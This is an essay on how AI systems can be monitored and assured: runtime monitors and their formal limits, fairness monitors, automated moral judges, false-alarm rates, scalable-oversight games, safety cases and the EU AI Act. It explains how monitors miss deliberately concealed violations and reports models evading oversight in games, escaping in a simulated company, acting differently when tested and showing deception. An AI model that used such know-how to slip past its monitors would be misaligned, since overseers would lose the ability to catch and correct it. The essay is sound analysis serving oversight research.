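*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) proposes building separate AI programs, called AI Guardians, to oversee the systems that do the work. It argues that people cannot oversee these systems alone. Systems that keep learning after release may drift from their programmers' guidelines, and no person can follow the changes in real time. Many systems are also opaque, sometimes even to their programmers, and they make numerous choices without asking anyone.

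The proposal includes several kinds of guardian.

| Guardian | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Investigates why something went wrong | Finding out why one manufacturer's drones keep crashing |
| Auditor | Reviews a system's decisions | Checking the treatments that software recommends in intensive care |
| Monitor | Accompanies a system that learns | Stopping a self-driving car from learning to speed by copying other drivers |
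| Enforcer | Acts on violations | Warning a military contractor about repeated hacks, then suspending its clearance if it ignores the warnings |
| Ethics bot | Works out its owner's values and guides other programs by them | Telling a person's financial software to invest only in socially responsible companies |

These jobs differ greatly in difficulty. Comparing a car's speed with the limit takes a speedometer and a map. An interrogator would have to consider sabotage, design flaws and faulty software, which is work for a team of engineers.

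Etzioni and Etzioni argue that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compare it to a circuit breaker, which is much simpler than a home's wiring and appliances but very reliable. The comparison is good, but it also suggests a limit. A breaker works because every overload shows up in one quantity, the current, so it can't detect hazards that leave the current unchanged, such as a heater too close to a curtain.

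### Rules with a moment of violation

Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends partly on the form of the rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule against ever printing the letter Q is also a safety property.

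Their definitions treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it contains a point of no return:

If a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, every sequence that begins with the first i steps of σ also breaks the rule.

A rule is a liveness property if no such point ever comes:

For every finite run α, there is some continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies the rule.

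"Never disclose a record without consent" is a safety property. Once an assistant discloses a record without consent, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and a monitor can identify the exact step where it happened. "Eventually report every error" is a liveness property. If the assistant makes an error on Monday and has not reported it by Friday, it may still report it on Saturday, so no finite log can prove a violation.

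Alpern and Schneider also proved that any rule that a single run either satisfies or breaks is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. One example is the rule "Hold each large payment until a manager approves it, and make sure a manager eventually does." A monitor can detect a payment sent before approval, but it can never establish that a manager will never approve a payment still on hold.

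Adding a deadline often solves this. "Report every error within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation occurs at a definite moment, when the 24 hours run out. A regulator who wants a checkable rule should therefore name a time rather than use words such as "eventually".

### Preventing a violation

Detecting a violation is less useful than preventing it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a system's steps and shut the system down just before a violation. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they can use only the steps taken so far in the current run and must intervene after a finite number of them.

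One of his examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second when the system reads a file, and after that it stops the system if the system tries to send a message.

A monitor for medical records could be almost as simple. For each patient it would store either "consent" or "no consent", change the entry when she gives or withdraws consent, and block any disclosure while the entry is "no consent". A person could check every transition by hand in a few minutes.

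The difficult part is connecting the monitor to the system. The monitor has to receive every disclosure, and Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in its code. If an assistant can put a patient's details into the name of a file it uploads, and nobody has counted uploads as disclosures, the monitor will let the details through. The system must also be unable to alter the monitor's entries.

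Monitors of this kind cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so it cannot prevent the violation. The 24-hour rule has the same problem, and shutting the assistant down would only ensure that it never reports the error. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or hold back actions can enforce some rules that monitors limited to stopping the program cannot. Such a monitor could send the report itself if it had information about the error.

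| Rule | When a monitor can detect a violation | Can it prevent one by stopping the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose a record without consent | When the system tries to disclose it | Yes |
| Report every error within 24 hours | When the deadline passes | No, because time keeps passing |
| Eventually report every error | Never | No |
| Approve loans equally often for two groups | Gradually, over many decisions | No, because no single decision breaks the rule |

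### Comparing many decisions

Unlike the others, the last rule in the table does not apply to single decisions. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, the refusal alone does not show that the bank treats women worse than men. Schneider describes a similar problem with information leaks. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor that observes one run has no access to other runs.

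A monitor can use statistics in place of the missing comparison when it checks fairness between groups. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built such monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*. They observe a long series of decisions and, after each one, estimate the gap between two groups as a range with a stated level of confidence. The monitors do not need access to the system's code. In experiments on bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

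Smaller gaps in approval rates take more decisions to detect. Suppose a bank approves about half of all applicants. With 100 applicants from each of two groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap between their approval rates is about 14 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 10,000 from each group, the margin is about 1.4 points. Several hundred applicants per group are usually enough to detect a gap of 10 points, but detecting a gap of one point takes tens of thousands.

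Checking after every decision also makes false alarms more likely. If the range has a 95% chance of being correct at any given moment, then over a long enough run even a perfectly fair bank will almost certainly set off an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also provide monitors whose ranges are all correct throughout the run with the stated probability. These ranges are wider, so the bank gets fewer false alarms but learns about real unfairness later.

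The monitors also depend on the assumption that the system's decisions follow unknown but fixed probabilities. If the bank replaces its software in June, an average for the whole year may describe neither version. Some definitions of fairness compare only applicants who would repay their loans, but a real bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that tracks such measures over time on a chart, and demonstrates it on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. The chart helps staff notice a problem but does not show which decisions to reverse. The monitors of Henzinger and colleagues also only raise warnings.

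### Automated moral judges

Bullying and manipulation can't be defined by a list of forbidden steps, so a monitor for such conduct has to interpret what it observes. Etzioni and Etzioni suggested that researchers could train machines on a collection of legal and ethical problems labeled with the desired outcomes. Oren Etzioni later worked on Delphi, a language model that was a well-known attempt to do this.

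*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an AI system trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from existing datasets and were made by crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay). A user could type a short description of an action and get a verdict.

Delphi could take some context into account. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it labelled ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, including during workdays, but justifiable during a meeting. It handled the law less well. Its developers noted that an emergency might excuse running a red light, but being in a hurry never should.

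The public found worse faults when the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 billion on Christmas presents for one's children wasteful, but spending $15 million okay. Visitors easily got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and some in favour of genocide. A disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

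*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a very good model of this kind could only mimic the population that supplied its data. This is a serious objection to calling Delphi a moral authority, but it matters less for a monitor. A bank might want to know which of its agent's messages most people would find unacceptable, as long as it remembers that the model reflects the opinions of that population.

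A figure such as 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Suppose each person shares the majority's view on 90% of cases, independently of everyone else. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of cases, and even a machine that always predicted the majority's view would match any one person's answers only 90% of the time. If people agreed on nearly everything, a score of 90% would be poor.

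Delphi also had an easier task than a monitor would. Somebody had already summarised the situation in a sentence, such as "ignoring a phone call from my boss". A monitor receives a log of everything an agent did, and has to work out that a call came in, who made it and whether the agent had a reason not to answer. A system that judges summaries well may still fail to detect violations in a log.

When Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version of *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in 2025, millions of people were relying on chatbots and other AI systems to help them make decisions. General-purpose models can judge conduct without special training in ethics, and researchers have tried them on longer records. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues had language models label harmful acts in more than half a million scenes from text-based adventure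 games, and reported that the models did this better than human annotators. In 2025 Thomas Kuntz and colleagues gave computer-operating agents 150 tasks, covering violations such as harassment and leaking data. Compared with human judgements of which runs were safe, their automated judge had an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms.

A judge at that level helps researchers compare two agents, because many of its errors will affect both. A monitor that runs all day needs to be much more accurate, because most of the acts it checks are harmless.

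### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose an agent performs a million acts, 100 of which are violations. A monitor detects 99% of the violations and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless acts.

| | Violations | Harmless acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alert | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor misses one violation, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are genuine. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work, to review them all. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alert without checking it properly.

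In general, if a share b of acts are violations, the monitor detects a share d of them, and it raises false alarms for a share f of harmless acts, then the share of alerts that are genuine is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When violations are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would add one genuine alert. To make half the alerts genuine, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. A false alarm rate of 10%, which an error rate like Delphi's might imply, would produce almost 100,000 false alerts.

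Accuracy, the share of acts that a monitor classifies correctly, is therefore a misleading measure. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate on these acts.

A second monitor can reduce the problem by checking only the alerts from the first. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will keep 98 of the genuine alerts and about 100 of the false ones, which a person can review in about two days. But independence is a strong assumption, because two language models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, such as classifying a joke as a threat. The second would then remove few of the false alarms.

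The problem is also smaller where violations are common. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were bad. If a monitor with the same error rates had checked those runs one by one, about 96% of its alerts would have been genuine on average. Monitors may therefore be more useful for checking an agent's behaviour in difficult tests, or its riskiest actions in ordinary use, than for checking everything it does.

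False alarms do more harm when the monitor blocks actions instead of reporting them. In the example, a bank that automatically stopped every suspicious payment would stop 9,999 legitimate ones. Drivers similarly complain that automatic emergency brakes sometimes stop the car suddenly for no reason and endanger the vehicles behind.

### Simple monitors and context

The consent monitor is easy to verify, but it will miss some violations that a person would recognise. Suppose an assistant tells a patient that ticking the consent box is a formality and that nobody will see her record. She ticks it, the monitor changes her entry to "consent", and the assistant sends the record to her employer. Or suppose the assistant never sends the record but tells the employer that she will be away for treatment every third week. The employer may guess that she has cancer, although the message contains no text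 from the record.

To catch these cases, a monitor would have to understand what the patient believed when she ticked the box and what an employer could infer from a schedule. It would need broad knowledge of language, medicine and people, much like the assistant's, so it would be close to general AI itself and about as hard to verify as the assistant. A monitor simple enough to verify would therefore miss violations that depend on context. Either kind of monitor can also miss violations that a system deliberately conceals.

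A simple monitor can still help by enforcing a stricter rule than the one people care about, since Schneider points out that any monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the weaker one. In the extreme case, the rule forbids everything, which is easy to enforce but makes the system useless. A less extreme rule could forbid a hospital's assistant to send any message to an employer once it has opened the patient's record. A monitor with two states can enforce this rule, and it would stop both leaks. It would also stop the assistant from sending an ordinary sick note, so a member of staff would have to send it.

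Another possibility is a monitor with general knowledge but only one task. A developer could train a language model only to flag messages that may pressure customers into borrowing. The model would be narrow in the sense that it has a single task, and it could do little harm itself if its only output were a flag. The developer could measure its error rates on such messages but could not prove that it recognises every kind of pressure.

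### Who monitors the monitor?

If a general model supervises the bank's agent, somebody has to check the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding more AI supervisors never solves this problem. He imagines a tower of systems, each verifying the one below it. He argues that a supervisor must be able to represent any computation to verify everything a general AI might do, so it must be a general AI too. If the supervisor also rewrites its own code, he concludes from his theorem about self-modification that no algorithm can certify its future verdicts. The same would be true of a third system that supervised the second, so the system at the top is uncertified however tall the tower is.

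Gumbau Mezquita thinks weaker supervisors fail, as finite tests do, because a system can misbehave on an input they never examine. He concludes that a supervisor is either too weak to detect every violation or too powerful for anyone to certify.

The argument about weaker supervisors does not apply well to a runtime monitor. A monitor at the agent's only outlet receives every action the agent takes, whatever input prompted it, including actions nobody thought to test. It may still misinterpret an action.

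The tower argument assumes that supervisors modify themselves. A bank could freeze its supervisor's weights and replace the model only after new tests. The theorem would then no longer apply, although a frozen general model would still be very hard to verify.

A more basic reply is that a checker only needs to be competent at its own rule. A short program that contains the rules of chess can detect an illegal move by the best chess computer, even though the program would lose every game to that computer. Small programs can check proofs from a much more capable AI for the same reason. The consent monitor only has to recognise a disclosure and look up an entry, not represent everything the assistant might compute. The regress ends with the monitor because people can verify it directly.

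Schneider notes that several such monitors can run together and enforce all of their rules. A bank could have one for payments, one for customer records and one for password changes, each small enough to verify separately.

This reply works only for rules that are exact enough for a small checker to apply. If the rule is "Do not manipulate customers", people will at some point have to rely on a judge that nobody has verified. Etzioni and Etzioni would let humans make the final decision and give every system, including the guardians, an off switch. That settles who has authority, but the people in charge may not find out about a violation, because they may depend on the same monitors for their information.

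Societies already accept a regress of this kind. An accountant checks a company's books and a regulator checks the accountant, and this catches a good deal of fraud even though nobody has proved that the regulator is honest. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of general supervisors cannot provide a guarantee, but a second supervisor may still catch violations that the first one missed. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

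### How often weaker overseers succeed

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different abilities play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If the opponent's score is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

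1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player who is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11. Each model had one score for general ability, based on how people rated its answers on a public website, and separate scores for overseeing and evading in each game. The researchers could use these scores to examine how much a difference in general ability matters for oversight.

The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the other side is 400 points ahead in general ability.

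| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out from a group discussion which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random players almost never win.

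Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages rather than observing them. They fitted lines to the scores from single games and used them to predict the outcome of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For each game they chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but a model that wrongly passed the first check might approve others like itself.

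In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped overseers but not their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones. The low figure for Backdoor Code may therefore be weaker evidence about deception than it first appears.

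The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers instructed the models to misbehave, and planning an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out. The models tested were available by early 2025, so the results do not measure how well today's models oversee one another. The results still give some reason to doubt that a much weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one when the task requires open-ended judgement.

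Engels and colleagues also tested a game in which extra ability eventually stops helping. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. A program a few lines long can follow this strategy, and no opponent, however intelligent, can beat it. In the experiment, models with more general ability played better, up to the point where they found this strategy.

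A weaker monitor can check addresses against an approved list however intelligent the agent is, because intelligence can't make an unapproved address match an approved one. No similar limit is known when the monitor must judge whether a message manipulates its reader, so a more capable agent may keep finding messages that the monitor misjudges.

The bank can sometimes replace the second kind of task with the first. It could require a two-day wait and a call from a member of staff before any loan takes effect, instead of relying on a monitor to detect whether the agent has pressured the customer. Some customers would still sign under pressure, but a small program can check that two days have passed and that someone has recorded the call before it releases the money.

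## What can law and regulators require if ethics cannot be guaranteed?

A legislature could require banks to wait two days before a loan arranged by AI takes effect, and an inspector could check compliance from the records. A law requiring AI systems to be ethical would be much harder to apply. Brennan considers proposals of the second kind, which set out ethical norms and legally oblige AI systems to follow them. Since no procedure can determine compliance in advance for every system, he asks whether the legal system could fill the gap. He is not optimistic so far. It is unclear which liability rules should apply when people use or misuse AI, and how those rules would work in a real case. He adds that current legal proposals may themselves be too hard to explain to meet the ethical norm of explicability.

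A duty to build ethical AI could be enforceable even if nobody can check in advance that a system will meet it, because courts already enforce many duties of this kind. No test can establish that new drivers will always drive carefully, so the state gives them a short test, sets speed limits and punishes those who drive dangerously. Similarly, a court could examine a single conversation to decide whether a bank's AI agent deceived a customer, without predicting what the agent would say in any others.

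By then the agent has already deceived the customer. Where mistakes can kill, regulators usually want evidence before anyone uses a product, and they have long accepted evidence that falls short of proof.

### How regulators license aircraft and medicines

Aviation regulators require any failure that would bring down an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Flight testing can't establish that, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on knowing how the aircraft works. For example, if three hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

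The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Investigators found the cause, and regulators then required design changes.

Medicines are different because scientists often know much less about how they work. Regulators rely mainly on trials in which researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative. A trial with a few thousand patients can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Regulators therefore approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, and manufacturers must keep reporting side effects.

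A law can evidently demand safety without demanding a guarantee. But the evidence for a general assistant is less informative than the evidence for aircraft and medicines. Its developers understand it far less well than engineers understand hydraulics, and its users keep finding uses that no trial covered. A language model might also detect that it is in a trial and act differently, which a drug cannot do. The comparison with aircraft and medicines therefore gives good support for licensing an AI system for a stated use, but much less for licensing one for any use.

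### Principles without enforcement

Many companies and governments have taken the less demanding step of publishing ethical principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, refers to at least 84 such initiatives. Many settled on principles close to the four that doctors learn: respecting people's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. He argues that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

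Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest, while private developers' main duty is to their shareholders. Over a long history, failures in medicine have led to specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. Hospitals have committees and precedents that turn "respect autonomy" into a consent procedure, while developers have to decide for themselves what "fair" means. A doctor who behaves badly can lose her licence, but a software engineer expelled from his professional association can usually keep working.

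Mittelstadt cites a study which found that a leading code of ethics for computing had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A review of research on professional codes found that they affect behaviour only when organisations make the codes part of their culture and actively enforce them.

"Guarantee" has a looser meaning here than in computer science. None of these obstacles is permanent, and legislators can create duties and sanctions, some of which the European Union has introduced since 2019. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as face recognition for the police. A licence might give an engineer a reason to refuse unethical work. But large teams build these systems, and Mittelstadt notes that people can rarely trace a problem to one member. Rules for organisations may therefore matter more, and he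 wants AI ethics to cover organisations too.

Existing law could also replace vague ethical principles as the standard for AI systems. *Law-Following AI* proposes giving AI agents legal duties about as broad as those of humans, and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy them. Legal terms such as "fraud" would give developers more guidance than "dignity", because courts have interpreted them for centuries. However, plenty of unethical conduct is legal, and many legal duties depend on what is "reasonable", which a small program cannot check.

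### An assurance case for ethics

Regulators in several industries ask for an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, for example, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from safety to ethics.

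The single top claim in the PRAISE template is that using the system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable. "Ethically acceptable" means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence, such as a trial, an audit of the training data or consultations with users.

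Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary service of self-driving taxis. The table shows how its four main principles apply.

| Principle | What the developers must support with evidence | Example from the taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Each group that is supposed to benefit really does | Passengers travel more easily and cheaply |
| Non-maleficence | The developers have identified the hazards and keep them under control | The cars do not injure pedestrians or misuse footage of them |
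| Respect for autonomy | The system does not manipulate people or take away their control | People nearby can stop or avoid a car that malfunctions |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed | Human taxi drivers who lose work get retraining or other compensation |

Transparency, a supporting principle, requires enough information for other people to check these claims. Justice has priority over the other principles. For instance, no group may bear risks without getting any benefit, so if pedestrians got only risk from the taxis, the developers would have to change the service or not deploy it. Finally, specialists and the people affected discuss the whole arrangement, going back and forth between their judgements about particular problems, wider ethical principles, and the technical and financial facts until everyone can endorse the result.

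The template lets a critic point to the exact claim she disputes, but it does not remove moral disagreement. A taxi driver might refuse any compensation, and somebody would have to decide whether his refusal was reasonable. Porter and colleagues warn that the most powerful parties must not dominate the discussion, but a template cannot stop them from doing so.

Christopher Burr and David Leslie proposed a similar method called ethical assurance, which also extends safety cases to ethical, social and legal concerns. They wanted developers to collect evidence throughout design, development and deployment, which makes it harder to write the argument after all the important decisions have been made.

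Even so, an assurance case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case missed serious fire hazards, and that the people involved had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

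### A short case for the reminder program

The medication reminder program is simple enough that its whole case fits in a table. Suppose the top claim is that the program is ethically acceptable for adults who manage up to ten medicines at home.

| Claim | Evidence for the reminder program | The same claim for a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users benefit | In a trial, people who use it miss fewer doses | Trials could support this for some uses |
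| The developers have identified the hazards | A list made with patients and pharmacists: wrong messages, outdated schedules, flat batteries, relatives who see the screen | Nobody can list what users will ask or who might suffer |
| The hazards are under control | A proof about the messages, a pharmacist who updates the schedule, a battery warning, and a setting that hides the drug's name | Developers can control only the hazards they know about |
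| Users keep their autonomy | Patients can turn it off, and it never pressures them | Tests can find some manipulation but not rule it out |
| The arrangement is fair | Large text and spoken messages for people with poor sight | The affected groups depend on the use |

The general assistant fails at the second claim. PRAISE requires developers to identify each hazard for each affected group, which is possible only if they know roughly what the system will do and where. The taxi service in the example operates in one area five miles wide. An assistant that anyone can use for anything has no such boundary, so its developers cannot show that their list of hazards is even nearly complete. The later claims depend on that list, so they fail too.

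OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff observed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring before restoring access. The new tests covered the failures that staff had seen, but others may remain.

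A developer can still write a good case for part of what the assistant does. If a clinic uses it only to turn doctors' letters into draft reminders, and a pharmacist approves each draft, the developer can list the hazards. The case would not cover patients who ask the same model for advice at home.

### Guards around the AI

Another approach is to rely less on the AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody understands trained networks well enough to show that they will almost never fail. They also consider guaranteed safe AI speculative, so they recommend surrounding the network with simpler systems that guard it, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

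The difficulty is that a guard may need AI too. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise them first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards, each simpler than or different from the one it guards, ending with one that engineers can verify. A bank could have a language model check its agent's messages for pressure, and a small program hold large payments until a member of staff approves them.

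Suppose each of three layers misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 1 in a million gets through all three. But if every layer misses the same 1 in 1,000 harmful actions, at least that many get through, and a fourth layer that also misses them would not help. An assurance case for the bank would need evidence that the layers fail in different ways, and the DC-10 shows how such evidence can mislead.

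Guards also need clear requirements, so they have the same trouble with manipulation as other monitors. For technologies that people use in unforeseen ways, Bloomfield and Rushby place more emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to recover from a failure and adapt. For example, a bank can refund a mistaken payment. They accept that resilience does not directly apply where a failure would be irreversible or catastrophic.

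They also warn against considering only the machine and its direct users. They cite researchers who applied a broader hazard analysis to an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs and found previously unrecognised hazards in the organisations and people around it.

### Safety cases for training

Developers of general AI have begun to use the language of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, as still new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training, before deployment. The company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases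 an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team has to explain how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report. Several senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

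These rules address some of what went wrong with the Nimrod, because they give somebody the job of attacking the argument. A training run also has a more definite context than a released assistant. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. A safety case for a training run can therefore concentrate on whether the model could escape or do damage from inside, and does not have to cover everything the public might later ask it.

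The main weakness is that OpenAI's leaders judge their own company's cases. The company has shown some willingness to act on bad results, since it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception than in the previous model. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but is not sure they would be enough.

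### Where the law separates narrow and general systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the most detailed attempt to write different rules for narrow and general AI. For most systems, the duties depend on the intended purpose, meaning the use and context that the provider specifies. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, while one that detects financial fraud is not. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. They have to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which is a much weaker requirement than proof. The reminder program would probably fall outside the Act because it only carries out rules that people wrote.

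This method does not work well for a model with no particular purpose, so the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

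An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. As of December 2026, the main dates are as follows.

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
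| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for general models therefore came into force before most of those for narrow systems, although narrow systems are easier to assure.

The two sets of rules overlap when a company builds a general model into a product. If a bank uses such a model to score borrowers, the scoring system is high-risk, whoever trained the model. But the rules leave a gap when people use a general assistant directly. A patient can ask it whether to double a dose, even if its provider never intended it as a medical product. The model may have passed tests for systemic risk, but nobody has had to show that it answers such questions safely.

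American rules for general AI focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the systemic risks in the EU Act and the catastrophic risks in California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Most ethical failures a bank's customer might encounter, such as mild deception, are too small to count as catastrophic.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 deals with audits, which let outsiders check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. Such audits are valuable, but a developer could pass one with tests that missed important faults.

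President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so Mittelstadt's objection to principles without sanctions applies to it.

Herbosch (2026) argues that neither sweeping ethical mandates nor regulatory inaction deals with the practical problems that opaque, unpredictable AI creates. Between those extremes, people disagree about how much evidence a developer should need before building or releasing a system, and who should bear the consequences if that decision is wrong. Four policies have prominent supporters.

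### Permit general AI only once it is shown safe

Roman Yampolskiy supports the strictest standard, that anything less than 100% safety is insufficient when the survival of humanity is at stake. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he concludes that the problem of controlling AI is not solvable and that the best people can hope for is safer AI.

The best argument for such a strict standard is that small risks accumulate and nobody can learn from an extinction. If humanity faced a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over a century would be 63%. Regulators could improve the DC-10 after the Sioux City crash because other aircraft and passengers remained.

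This position depends on the strongest impossibility claim, that nobody could ever be sure of controlling an AI as capable as the ones Yampolskiy fears. The theorems about universal checkers do not establish that, because they do not rule out a proof about one system. And if complete certainty is impossible, a rule that requires it would permanently ban general AI and forgo any cures or discoveries it might provide.

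The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a more attainable condition. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This requires only that nobody can show such safety now, not that showing it is impossible. The main objection is practical, since a ban would have to bind every country able to build superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), competition between companies and with China already hinders a coordinated slowdown, which would demand much less than a ban.

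### Prefer narrow or non-agentic systems

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers should not build AI that combines high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy. They could still build systems with one or two of these features, such as a very capable tool for predicting protein shapes. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own and take no actions.

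People would keep many of the benefits of AI under this policy, and developers would build systems that are easier to assure. The policy depends on two claims, that nobody can specify the right conduct for an open range of tasks and that nobody can verify what an autonomous agent will do over a long period. The first is well supported. The second holds for agents in general, but not for every agent, since an operator can restrict an agent to a few simple actions.

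Narrow systems are not automatically safe, however. In 2022 researchers reported that a tool for discovering medicines had suggested 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, after they changed it to favour toxic molecules instead of harmless ones. A system that only answers questions can also become part of an agent. A programmer could ask it which step would best achieve some goal, have another program carry out the step, and repeat. Regulators would therefore have to control how people connect such systems as well as how they build them.

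### Accept graded evidence and keep monitoring

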